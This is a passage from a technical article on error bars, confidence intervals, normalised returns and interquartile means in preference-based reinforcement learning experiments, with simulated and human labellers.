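With three runs, the interval always stretches from the worst run to the best. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely ways to draw three scores, and one of them is the lowest score three times. Its probability is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% the program discards at each end, and the same is true for the highest score. If the distribution is symmetric, all three runs land on the same side of the true mean one time in four, so this "95%" interval covers the mean only 75% of the time.

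Five runs are better but still too few for the bootstrap. For the invented returns, the bootstrap interval is 662 to 798, while the t-interval is 628 to 852. The bootstrap interval is too narrow partly because resampling reproduces the standard deviation with divisor $n$ rather than $n-1$, and partly because the method does not account for the uncertainty in that standard deviation. For normally distributed scores, its coverage with five runs is roughly 84%, slightly lower than the coverage of an interval of ±1.96 standard errors.

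The bootstrap interval extends 78 points below the mean and 58 above, which is sensible because the run that scored 590 is far below the others. But the bootstrap can only resample scores that occurred, so if the sample contains no failed runs, none of the resamples will.

Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap by default and the t-interval when a plot of the scores looks approximately normal. This is good advice for 30 runs. With five runs, a plot can reveal one obvious outlier but can't show whether the distribution has a long tail. The t-interval is probably better at that size if there is no reason to expect occasional failures, and printing all five scores next to it takes almost no space.

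### Bands around learning curves

A learning curve shows the mean true return at successive points in training. To draw a confidence band, researchers normally calculate a confidence interval at each evaluation and shade the area between the upper and lower ends. This pointwise band covers the true mean with the stated probability at any single step chosen in advance.

A 95% pointwise band has a less than 95% chance of covering the whole curve. If a curve had ten evaluations with independent errors, the band would cover all ten true means with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Real errors aren't independent, because the same agents produce the scores at neighbouring steps, so the probability usually lies between 60% and 95%.

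A reader who picks out an interesting step from a finished plot needs a wider band than one built from a separate 95% interval at each evaluation. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error among the evaluations, so ten evaluations would each get a 99.5% interval. With five runs, this raises the multiplier from 2.78 to 5.60 and the half-width from 1.24 to 2.50 standard deviations. The correction is conservative when neighbouring scores are correlated.

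A simpler solution is to choose one summary number per run before looking at the curves, such as the final return or the average over the whole curve, which Patterson and colleagues use as their main summary of performance during learning. The ordinary interval formula then applies to those numbers, and the band serves only as an illustration.

The mean curve can also look unlike any single agent's curve. Suppose each of five agents jumps from 0% to 100% success on a task, but at different times. When two of them have learned it, the mean is 40% and the standard deviation is 55 percentage points. A band of one standard deviation either side of the mean then runs from −15% to 95%, although every agent is at either 0% or 100%. By the end of training all five succeed and the band disappears. A wide band in the middle of training may therefore mean that agents learn at different speeds, even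 if they end up equally good.

Patterson and colleagues saw a milder version of this with DQN on Mountain Car. They ranked 50 agents by average return and plotted the one in the middle. Its curve fluctuated considerably more from step to step than the mean curve. Plotting some individual runs as thin lines would make such behaviour visible.

Smoothing makes these plots harder to interpret. Suppose that agents differ persistently with a standard deviation of 60, and that each agent's score also fluctuates independently from one evaluation to the next with a standard deviation of 80. At a single evaluation, the total standard deviation is

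$$\sqrt{60^2+80^2}=100.$$

If the researcher first replaces each agent's score with its average over 16 evaluations, the standard deviation falls to

$$\sqrt{60^2+\frac{80^2}{16}}\approx 63.$$

The band is now more than a third narrower, and extra smoothing could never bring it below 60. If the researcher instead calculates the band from the raw scores and then smooths its edges, it looks tidier but stays about as wide as before.

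Researchers could legitimately smooth learning curves before or after calculating the band around them. Smoothing first gives a narrower band because it describes average performance over a stretch of training, which is easier to estimate than performance at one moment. But that band would hide a short collapse, such as the temporary drops in true score that Ibarz and colleagues saw with noisy labels. A caption should therefore give the length of the smoothing window and the order of the two steps.

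### Bars that reach impossible values

A symmetric error bar can extend beyond the possible scores. With 20% of labels flipped, Cheng and colleagues report a success rate of 41.2 ± 48.0% for RIME on the Hammer task, a range of −7% to 89%. On Button Press, 92.2 ± 15.6% reaches 108%. Yang and colleagues tested their method on PointMass, where the agent steers a point to a goal and returns can't be negative. Without its fine-tuning stage, the method scored 116.7 ± 120.2 for one goal and 11.7 ± 20.2 for another, and both ranges extend below zero.

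These standard deviations are not mistakes. A standard deviation is defined for any distribution of scores, but "mean plus or minus one standard deviation" describes a typical range only when the distribution is roughly symmetric. The five Hammer success rates have a mean of 41.2%, so their standard deviation can be at most 48.1 with the divisor $n$, or 53.7 with $n-1$. The reported 48.0 is close to the maximum in either case, so some agents must have succeeded nearly every time and others almost never. Reporting that "two of five runs solved the task" would be more informative, if the scores support it.

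Turning such a standard deviation into a t-interval isn't informative. For Hammer, the interval is 41.2 ± 59.6%, or −18% to 101%, which includes every possible success rate. The t-interval formula isn't reliable for scores this far from normal, but five runs do barely constrain the mean here.

Skewed returns can also produce error bars that are too short. Patterson and colleagues trained an algorithm called EQRC on Mountain Car, where the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal, and limited episodes to 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. A low limit caps how badly a stuck agent can score, so it raised the mean and greatly reduced the variance between runs. The original task had no early limit, but a popular software library later added the 200-step limit. A researcher who used the library's setting would get a shorter error bar even though the algorithm was no more reliable.

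### What papers with simulated teachers report

Most experiments with simulated teachers report standard deviations, usually from three to ten runs. The table lists some of these experiments in order of publication. "Unstated" means that the main description of the experiments omits the detail, although an appendix or the released code might include it. Multiplying the printed bar by the factor in the last column gives the half-width of a 95% t-interval for the mean, assuming normally distributed scores.

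| Experiment | Runs | Bar or shading | What varied between runs | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari scores | 3 | Standard deviation | Unstated, but all runs used the same demonstrations | 2.48 |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | 10 | Standard deviation | Unstated | 0.72 |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref main results | 10 | 95% interval for the interquartile mean | Unstated | None needed |
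| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref learning curves | 10 | Standard deviation | Unstated | 0.72 |
| Cheng and colleagues, RIME learning curves | 10 | Standard deviation | Unstated | 0.72 |
| Cheng and colleagues, RIME summary of results | 10 per error rate | Standard deviation over runs and five error rates | Error rate and, with it, the number of labels; otherwise unstated | Not possible |
| Cheng and colleagues, other RIME teachers and label budgets | 5 | Standard deviation | Unstated | 1.24 |
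| *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* | 5 | Standard deviation in the text, standard error in the caption of the learning curves | Seeds, but what they control is unstated | 1.24 or 2.78 |
| Yang and colleagues, main results | 5 | Standard deviation | Seeds; whether each seed had new preference pairs is unstated | 1.24 |
| Yang and colleagues, curves against training time | 3 | Standard deviation | Seeds; whether each seed had new preference pairs is unstated | 2.48 |

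Error bars of the same length can therefore represent very different amounts of uncertainty about the mean. A standard deviation of 50 corresponds to a 95% interval of ±36 in the PEBBLE experiments but ±124 in the Atari experiments. Yang and colleagues report 249.5 ± 74.5 over five seeds for their full method on a running task, which gives a 95% t-interval of about 157 to 342.

B-Pref's main results are the only ones in the table with a confidence interval. They are interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the other means.

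The conflicting labels in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* matter because the standard deviation of five runs is 2.24 times the standard error. A reader could resolve the conflict by comparing a shaded band with the printed standard deviation for the same task at the same step. The caption is wrong if the band extends one standard deviation on each side of the mean, and probably right if it extends less than half that far.

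The RIME summary pools runs from five error rates, so its standard deviation mixes variation between runs with the effect of error rates that the experimenters set deliberately. PEBBLE's pooled result on the Walker task is 692 ± 193. In separate five-run experiments, its return was 749 ± 123 with 10% of labels flipped and 431 ± 157 with 30% flipped. The pooled standard deviation is larger than either of these because the mean falls as the error rate rises. Dividing 193 by the square root of the total number of runs wouldn't give a valid standard error, because the five error rates are fixed conditions. The researcher should instead calculate the variance between runs at each rate and then combine those variances.

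Other spreads in these papers include variation from sources other than repeated runs. Ibarz and colleagues summarised performance over all nine Atari games with box plots, whose boxes and whiskers show differences between games. The standard deviations in the SARA experiments described earlier include variation between evaluation episodes as well as between seeds. Yang and colleagues took some results for competing methods from other publications. The figure after the plus-minus sign in those results depends on the original experimenters' choices, which may differ from those of Yang and colleagues.

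### What varied between the runs

The column on what varied has the biggest gap in the table. "Ten runs" presumably means ten seeds, but the runs could still share the simulated teacher's random seed or the starting positions at evaluation.

What varies between seeds matters more in experiments with fixed label sets. Yang and colleagues trained with 2,000 preference pairs under their main protocol. If all five seeds used the same pairs, the standard deviations exclude variation between label sets, and converting them to standard errors or confidence bands cannot add it.

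Runs usually share hyperparameters too. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for each environment. Patterson and colleagues explain why tuning can bias a result if the researcher reports the same runs used to choose the hyperparameters. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and the researcher tests each with five runs, so that each mean has a standard error of 40 points. On average, the highest of the ten means will be about 62 points above the true mean, and its error bar will not show this bias.

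They suggest choosing the setting with one group of seeds and evaluating it with new ones. This removes the upward bias in the chosen setting's estimated performance, but the new interval doesn't include the uncertainty about which setting is best. With ten runs per setting during tuning and 100 in the final evaluation, the result could be a very precise estimate of a mediocre setting's performance.

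### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. Authors originally had to state whether they reported error bars, for example over repeated runs with different random seeds. Under the 2024 and 2025 checklists, they have to state whether they report suitable and correctly defined error bars, or other appropriate information about statistical significance. They answer yes, no or not applicable and justify the answer. A "no" isn't automatically a reason for rejection.

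To answer yes, authors need error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims. The accompanying guidelines also tell them to:

- identify the sources of variation that the error bars capture, such as initialisation or the division of the data;
- explain the method of calculation and its assumptions;
- make clear whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error;
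- avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values when the distribution is asymmetric.

The conference's guidelines, which can change from year to year, allow bars of one standard error if they are labeled as such. They also recommend reporting a "2-sigma" bar rather than claiming 96% confidence when authors haven't verified that the errors are normal. That label is sensible, but the bar may still be too short, because two standard errors from five normally distributed runs cover the true mean only 88% of the time.

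These guidelines didn't apply to most of the papers in the table, which come from other conferences or earlier years, but they are still a useful standard. Most of the listed experiments would satisfy the guideline on stating what the error bars represent, though most would fall short on identifying the sources of variation, at least in their main text.

A short caption for the invented experiment could meet all of the guidelines: "Mean true return of five runs. Each run had its own initial weights, queries, simulated label errors and evaluation episodes. The bar is a 95% t-interval, which assumes normally distributed run scores. Individual scores: 590, 730, 770, 790, 820." Readers who prefer a different interval can calculate it from the listed scores.

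## Normalised returns and averages over tasks

A return of 740 is respectable on Walker but poor on Button Press, where the agents in earlier tables often scored over 2,000. Researchers who want one figure for several tasks first have to put the scores on a common scale. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues do this by division:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average true return of the preference-trained agents}}{\text{average true return of agents trained on the true reward}}.$$

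A value of 0.84 means that the preference-trained agents earned 84% of the return of similar agents trained directly on the reward. These reference agents use SAC and PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithms underlying the two preference-based methods in B-Pref, and they get the same pre-training without a teacher. On the two robot-arm tasks, Lee and colleagues instead use the success rate, which already lies between 0 and 1, so 0.84 on Button Press doesn't mean the same thing as 0.84 on Walker.

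The ratio also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of a 1,000-step episode doesn't change which policy is best, but it turns 800/950, or 0.84, into 1,800/1,950, or 0.92. With negative returns the ratio can even reverse the order: an agent that scores −100 against a reference of −200 gets 0.5, although it did better. *R2R2* (2026), which normalises scores by a baseline algorithm's average over its seeds, avoids the reversal with

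$$1 + \frac{S - B}{|B|},$$

where $S$ is the agent's score and $B$ the baseline's average. This equals $S/B$ when $B$ is positive and gives 1.5 in the example. It still behaves badly if $B$ is close to zero.

### The error in the denominator

The reference agents also vary from run to run, so the denominator has a standard error of its own. The delta method, which treats a function as a straight line over the range of likely errors, gives the effect on the ratio. Write $A$ for the numerator and $B$ for the denominator. If they are off by small amounts $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$, the ratio $R = A/B$ is off by a relative amount of about $\Delta A/A - \Delta B/B$. When the two groups of runs are independent, the variances of these relative errors add:

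$$SE(R) \approx |R|\sqrt{\left(\frac{SE_A}{A}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{SE_B}{B}\right)^2}.$$

Suppose the preference-trained agents average 800 and the reference agents 950, each with a standard error of 60. The relative errors are 7.5% and 6.3%, which combine to 9.8%, so the normalised return is 0.84 with a standard error of about 0.083. Treating the 950 as exact would give a standard error of 60/950, or 0.063.

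The difference between the two standard errors can change a paper's conclusion. With a multiplier of 1.96, which is already too small for a few runs, the smaller standard error gives an interval of 0.72 to 0.97, and the paper would report that preferences fall short of the true reward. The correct standard error gives 0.68 to 1.00, which leaves the question open.

The formula needs a further term if the numerator and denominator are correlated, for example because both groups were evaluated from the same starting positions. It also becomes unreliable when the denominator is very noisy, because a straight line then approximates $1/B$ poorly. A bootstrap handles both problems by resampling the preference runs and the reference runs, keeping any pairing between them, and recomputing the ratio each time. Dividing every score by a fixed average *before* the bootstrap leaves out the denominator's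 error. B-Pref's published intervals probably have this flaw, because the software library used to compute them resamples whatever scores it receives.

On a single task, a shared denominator can't change the ranking of methods. If a second method averages 700, the two normalised returns are 0.84 and 0.74. With a reference of 890 they would be 0.90 and 0.79, and with one of 1,010 they would be 0.79 and 0.69. The ratio stays at 8 to 7, but any absolute claim, such as "reaches 90% of the performance of true-reward training", depends on the returns that the reference runs happened to get.

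Averages over tasks do not have this protection, because each task's denominator determines that task's weight. Suppose method A beats method B by 100 points on one task and loses by 100 on another. With denominators of 950 and 900, B has the higher average normalised return. If the second denominator had been 1,000, A would have had the higher average.

Some benchmarks avoid the problem of estimating a denominator by using fixed constants. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* uses scaling factors supplied with each environment. These constants may be somewhat arbitrary, but they are the same for everyone.

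### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

Averaging normalised scores can still cause problems. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined several popular benchmarks, including a set of 55 Atari games on which a random agent scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Two algorithms scored above 50 on James Bond, which alone adds more than 0.9 to each algorithm's mean over the 55 games, about as much as human-level play on all the others would add. The median can be too insensitive to low scores, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

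Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as a compromise. To compute it, they pool the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. For the five invented returns from earlier, the interquartile mean is about 764, compared with a mean of 740, because the run that scored 590 is discarded.

An interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs, but a quarter of five runs isn't a whole number, and papers handle the fraction differently. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports interquartile means from three seeds by counting fractions of a run. The middle return counts fully and the other two count a quarter each, so the middle run gets two thirds of the total weight and the result is close to a median. A program that discards only whole runs would discard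 none and return the ordinary mean.

Agarwal and colleagues compute the confidence interval with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs with replacement separately within each task, so that every task keeps its original number of runs. They then take the interquartile mean of all the resampled runs together. The interval comes from the percentiles of 50,000 such means, as in the ordinary percentile bootstrap.

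Pooling tasks makes the bootstrap usable with fewer runs per task. Agarwal and colleagues tested this using 200 runs of one algorithm on each of 26 Atari games. They drew small samples of these runs and counted how often the bootstrap interval covered the value from all 200. For aggregate scores, coverage near 95% required about 5 to 10 runs per game. For the mean score on a single game, it required at least 20 to 30, and on many games even 30 were too few.

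Three runs were also too few for aggregates. Resampling understates the spread of a small sample, so with three runs the interval for a mean is about 18% too short. Adding tasks doesn't fix this, because it happens on every task. Even with very many tasks, a nominal 95% interval for a mean would cover the true value only about 89% of the time with three runs per task, compared with 92% for five and 94% for ten.

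B-Pref reports a separate interquartile mean for each task, from ten runs, with an interval from the same software, so its estimates don't benefit from pooling across tasks. With one task there is only one stratum, and the method reduces to an ordinary bootstrap of ten scores. Judging by the single-game results on Atari, these intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

### How far a few runs can stray

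The main evidence that this matters comes from Atari 100k, a benchmark in which agents have 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each of 26 games. Most published results on it were medians over games from three or five runs, reported without an interval. Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms 100 times on every game. They then repeatedly drew a few of the 100 runs at random and recomputed the median, which showed how much a published result could have differed by chance. Including some further checks, the study used 18,200 training runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

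Several published medians were far from the average the same algorithm achieved in this exercise. The published ranking of two algorithms, OTR and DER, was probably wrong.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" compared the SPR algorithm with a copy whose scores were artificially raised, to see how many runs a reliable comparison takes. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Even with an unchanged copy, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%. Detecting improvements in the interquartile mean took far fewer runs.

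The median over games also has a bias that repetition doesn't average out. Noise in each game's average can change which games are in the middle, which shifts the expected median. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a competing algorithm. Between three runs and 100, the expected interquartile mean shifted by only 0.006, compared with 0.05 for the expected median.

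Some of the apparent progress came from a different scoring rule. Papers usually report the score at the end of training, but one algorithm, CURL, had been scored by the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the older DER the same way, it scored well above CURL. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* uses a milder version of this rule, averaging the return over eight consecutive evaluations and eight seeds, then reporting the highest such average during training. Averaging greatly reduces the noise, and the competing methods are scored the same way, but the maximum of several noisy averages still tends to be too high.

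The same mechanisms apply to preference-based experiments, where the learned reward can add further variation. The specific numbers of runs don't apply, because none of these experiments used preferences.

### When a minority of runs collapse

The interquartile mean is well justified when extreme scores come from unusual *tasks*. Patterson and colleagues accept it for collections such as Atari, where some games are trivial and others nearly impossible, and report that its proponents told them this was its original purpose. They object to using it to discard unusual *runs*, since doing so ignores defects in the algorithm. In their experiments with DQN, some agents on the Lunar Lander task flew away and collected enormous penalties until the episode was cut off. On Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately.

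Agents with learned rewards are likely to have the same problem, because a reward model can extrapolate badly in some runs and well in others. Suppose ten runs on one task have normalised returns of 0.9 in eight cases and 0.1 in two. The mean is 0.74. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs, including both failures, so it is 0.90, the same as if every run had scored 0.9. Yet a single training run with this method has about a one in five chance of failing.

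When scores take only two values, the interquartile mean works rather like a majority vote. The table shows both averages for a very large number of runs that each score either 0.9 or 0.1.

| Share of runs that fail | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Failures don't affect the interquartile mean until they exceed a quarter of the runs, after which each additional failure counts twice as much as it would in an ordinary mean. Occasional successes on a very hard task don't raise a method's score.

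The narrower interval disappears too. In the ten-run example, the percentile bootstrap gives 0.50 to 0.90 for the mean and 0.50 to 0.90 for the interquartile mean, because in both cases the ends correspond to resamples with five failures and with none. An interquartile mean that sits at the very top of its own interval is a useful warning sign. (The narrower intervals on Atari were mainly in comparison with the median. For bell-shaped scores, the ordinary mean is more precise than either.)

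Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the statistic in a preference-based experiment. Their method starts from a flawed reward function written by a person and learns a correction from simulated preferences. They first ran three seeds and then added six, for each of five methods in four environments. Each seed repeats the whole experiment with new initial weights, new trajectories to compare and new labels, so the spread includes variation from all three. They discard the two best and two worst of the nine scores and average the middle five, because they found that returns were heavy-tailed or bimodal in several settings.

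The interquartile mean is a reasonable choice when returns are heavy-tailed, but it is risky when they fall into two clusters. If a method collapses in one run in five, about 74% of nine-run samples contain at most two collapses, and the interquartile mean of those samples is the same as if every run had succeeded.

### Showing the failures

With ten runs, the simplest remedy is to plot each one as a dot. Readers would then immediately see the two failures at 0.1, whichever average the paper reports.

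For larger experiments, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a performance profile, a curve that shows the share of runs scoring above each threshold $\tau$. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs on each, its height is

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs that score above } \tau}{MN}.$$

In the ten-run example, the curve is at 100% for thresholds below 0.1, drops to 80% at 0.1 and falls to zero at 0.9. The first drop is the failure rate. For scores that can't be negative, the area under the curve is the mean, 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. A single extreme run can move the curve by at most $1/MN$ at any threshold, so outliers have little effect on the profile but are still visible in it.

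If one method's profile is above another's everywhere, the first method is the better choice for anyone who prefers higher scores. But profiles often cross. On the Atari games, the algorithm IQN seems to beat Rainbow at thresholds above twice the human score and lose to it at lower thresholds, which a single average would not show.

A plateau at 80% in a profile pooled over tasks could mean that one run in five fails on each task, which is a reliability problem, or that every run fails on one task in five, which is a capability problem. The pooled profile cannot distinguish the two, so a preference-based experiment with only a few tasks should report a separate profile for each task.

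A failure rate is even shorter, provided the researcher defines failure before looking at the scores. It also needs an interval. If two of ten runs fail, the 95% interval for the true failure rate is about 3% to 56%, and if none fail, the interval still extends up to 31%. These intervals assume only that the runs are independent.

Even a low failure rate applies only to policies trained alongside their reward models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewards learned during training failed when used to train a new policy from scratch. They trained new policies on their own repaired rewards in three environments, and the results were near-optimal. But in a simulation of glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had while the reward was being learned.

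### New tasks

The stratified bootstrap resamples runs but keeps the tasks fixed. *FERPO* (2026) states this explicitly and uses the method to summarise results on several sets of simulated robot tasks. One set has 22 tasks, with between 7 and 20 seeds each. The paper gives every task a weight of 1/22, divided equally among its seeds, so that tasks with more seeds don't count more. The resulting interval describes how the average over these 22 tasks might change with new seeds, but gives no information about performance on other tasks.

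Suppose a method is tested on four tasks, the number in B-Pref, and its average scores are 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, so the overall mean is 0.70. If runs on each task have a standard deviation of 0.15 and there are ten runs per task, the standard error of the overall mean for these four tasks is $0.15/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.024. If the tasks were a random sample from a larger population, the standard error would instead be based on the standard deviation of the four task averages, which is 0.25. It would be $0.25/\sqrt 4$, or about 0.12, which is five times as large, and more runs would hardly reduce it. With only four tasks, the 95% t-interval would extend from 0.30 to 1.10.

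Agarwal and colleagues made the same comparison on the 55 Atari games by resampling the games as well as the runs, which made the intervals much wider. This calculation is appropriate for a claim about similar games in general, but it assumes that the tasks are a fair sample. B-Pref's tasks are not a fair sample, because Lee and colleagues deliberately chose ones with frequent rewards and direct readings of the robot's state. They left out camera images and sparse rewards, which bring difficulties of their own, so resampling the four tasks cannot show how a method would perform with either.

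Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on about 30 slightly modified versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes made the game easier or altered only its appearance. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. Every type of agent they tested did significantly worse overall on the modified games. They didn't retrain the agents, so their result applies to the finished policies and not to the methods that produced them. A preference-based method might do well on a modified task after new labels and new training, even if all of its old policies fail there, but finding out would require an experiment on that task.

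## Experiments with human labellers

An extra run with a simulated teacher takes only computing time, but one with human labellers can also require thousands of new answers. Two of the best-known experiments with human labellers relied on a single run per task.

### One run per task

Christiano and colleagues averaged each simulated-teacher learning curve over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games. Each human-teacher curve shows a single run, trained on 700 labels for a robot task or 5,500 for a game. Contractors labelled most of the tasks, but an author labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short.

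The number of human runs in the 2018 Atari experiments is less clear. Ibarz and colleagues include human-labelled agents in their main chart, and according to its caption, the vertical lines show the standard deviation across three runs of each experiment. However, according to the captions of two other figures, only one human run was available. Those figures compare the reward learned in that run with the reward from the most successful simulated-teacher seed, which favours the simulated teacher. If there were three seeds to choose from, the best would beat the single human run three times out of four even if the type of teacher made no difference.

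One run can show that a method can work. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught the Hopper robot to do backflips with 900 of their own labels, in less than an hour. But with one success in one run, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 2.5% to 100%.

A single run also has no standard deviation, so a comparison has to borrow one. Suppose that $n$ simulated-teacher runs have mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, and that human-labelled runs vary just as much. If the scores are normally distributed, a single human run with score $y$ differs significantly from the simulated runs, at the 5% level, only if

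$$|y-\bar x| > t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}}.$$

To differ significantly at the 5% level, the human run would have to be 3.0 standard deviations from the mean of five simulated runs, or 5.0 from the mean of three. With five simulated runs and the invented method's standard deviation of 90, that is about 270 points. Christiano and colleagues write that human labels "significantly outperformed" simulated ones on Ant, but they report no significance test. The contractors' preference for upright robots makes the result believable, although a lucky run could also have contributed.

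Claims about human labels across tasks have better support than claims about individual tasks. Christiano and colleagues found human labels typically slightly less effective than simulated ones across eight robot tasks, each with a separate human run. Chance is unlikely to have shifted most of these runs in the same direction. On any one task, however, the effect of using human labels is confounded with random variation in that run and the habits of whoever labelled it.

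### The price of ten runs

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for a day of computing and $36 for 5,000 labels (five hours of work at the US minimum wage), or $61 in total. Ten human-labelled runs would have cost about $610 per game, or $4,270 for all seven games, compared with $250 per game for ten runs with a simulated teacher. The robot tasks needed only 700 labels per run, which cost about $5 at the same rate, so labels for ten runs on all eight tasks would have cost around $400.

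At $20 an hour, the labels for one Atari run would cost $100 and ten runs would cost $1,250. These are low estimates, and labelling can be slower. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 labels an hour, so their full set of 6,800 would take about nine hours. Even so, the cost is small for a research laboratory.

Scheduling was probably a bigger obstacle than money, because people have to label while the agent trains. Christiano and colleagues had contractors sign up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and they attribute some of the gap between human and simulated labels to uneven labelling rates. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, people labelled new clips about every six hours, or every 12 training iterations. A run had 500 iterations, so it would take about ten days at that pace. Ten runs could proceed in parallel, but someone would have to label clips for all of them four times a day.

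Many later papers avoided the problem by not recruiting labellers. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their method with people other than the authors, and 41% of the studies with human participants included non-experts.

### A crowd of 2,033 labellers

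Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a much larger experiment with human labellers. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, and compared human labels with those of an error-free simulated teacher.

Training lasted 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of labelling between steps 10,000 and 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of segments. They could prefer either segment, declare a tie or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label, and the experimenters discarded pairs for which the majority couldn't tell, at most 27 in a round. They drew ten random subsamples of 100 pairs from the rest to train ten versions of the reward model. After ten rounds, each agent had learned from 1,000 labels.

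Metcalf and colleagues compute the normalised return at each step and average it over training. The table shows the averages before and after the last round of labelling, along with the paper's bracketed figures.

| Task | Labels | Steps 0–190,000 | Steps 190,000–500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | Human | 0.59 (0.12) | 0.61 (0.03) |
| Stand | Simulated | 0.60 (0.19) | 0.96 (0.03) |
| Walk | Human | 0.56 (0.14) | 0.80 (0.03) |
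| Walk | Simulated | 0.54 (0.28) | 0.91 (0.03) |
| Run | Human | 0.40 (0.18) | 0.53 (0.03) |
| Run | Simulated | 0.42 (0.27) | 0.60 (0.05) |

Human and simulated labels led to nearly the same average performance up to the last round. After that round, the agents with simulated labels did better on all three tasks, and by a wide margin on Stand.

The paper doesn't define the bracketed figures. Since the returns are averages over ten seeds, a reader would probably take the brackets for the spread between seeds, but the numbers don't fit. For Walk with simulated labels, the paper also gives 0.77 (0.25) for the whole of training. The early period makes up 38% of the steps and the late period 62%. If the brackets were standard deviations of the seeds' average scores, the figure for the whole of training could be at most 0.38 × 0.28 + 0.62 × 0.03, or about 0.125. A standard deviation over training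 steps fits much better:

$$\sqrt{0.38\times 0.28^2+0.62\times 0.03^2+0.38\times 0.62\times(0.91-0.54)^2}\approx 0.25.$$

The other five rows fit the same formula to within rounding. So the bracketed numbers mainly measure how much the returns changed during training, and the late ones are small because the curves had levelled off. The formula would also fit if the experimenters had pooled returns from all seeds and steps, in which case the numbers would include some variation between seeds. Either way, dividing them by $\sqrt{10}$ doesn't give a standard error. The paper's learning curves do have standard errors over ten seeds.

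### Did the ten seeds share their queries?

In a complete repetition of the experiment, each seed would have its own queries, drawn from its own agent's behaviour. Metcalf and colleagues don't say explicitly whether they did this, but the number of answers makes it very unlikely. The 2,033 participants gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 in total. Three tasks, each with ten rounds of 200 pairs and 50 answers per pair, would require 300,000 answers if the seeds shared queries. Separate queries for each of the ten seeds would require three million.

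The seeds therefore almost certainly shared one set of queries on each task. The paper doesn't specify which agent's behaviour supplied the later queries. If it was one of the ten agents, the other nine learned partly from judgements about that agent's behaviour, and their own mistakes were less likely to be labelled.

This weakens the evidence for the late gap between human and simulated labels. The standard errors in the learning curves measure variation across seeds with roughly the same human labels, but a new stream of queries might have produced a different gap. The gap has the same direction on all three tasks, which adds a little evidence, but this would happen by chance one time in four if both directions were equally likely on each task.

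Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people guide the agent less well once its behaviour is close to the goal. This may be because the labellers had a slightly different aim from the benchmark. In the paper's example, the agent trained on human labels for the walking task runs, with both feet off the ground at once. Random disagreement doesn't seem to be the main reason, because agreement between labellers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

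The first round allows a cleaner comparison because the human and simulated labels covered the same pairs. After 20,000 further training steps, human labels gave the higher normalised return on all three tasks: 0.66 against 0.54 on Stand, 0.87 against 0.69 on Walk and 1.01 against 0.96 on Run. The paper attributes this to the many ties the crowd declared, since the simulated teacher declared none. That explanation agrees with the good results of B-Pref's Equal teacher on the four-legged robot. However, the returns are means over ten seeds with no measure of spread, so readers can't tell whether the 0.05 difference on Run is meaningful. A score near 1 also isn't impressive this early, because the reference agent has had little training too.

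### What the subsamples capture

Giving each seed its own 100 pairs is better than giving every seed the same 100, because it brings some of the label variation into the spread between runs. The calculation is easy for a simple average, such as the share of pairs in which the crowd prefers the faster robot. If this quantity has variance $S^2$ over individual pairs, an average over 100 fresh pairs has variance $S^2/100$. Drawing 100 pairs without replacement from a pool of $N$ gives averages that vary around the pool's own average with variance

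$$\frac{S^2}{100}\left(1-\frac{100}{N}\right).$$

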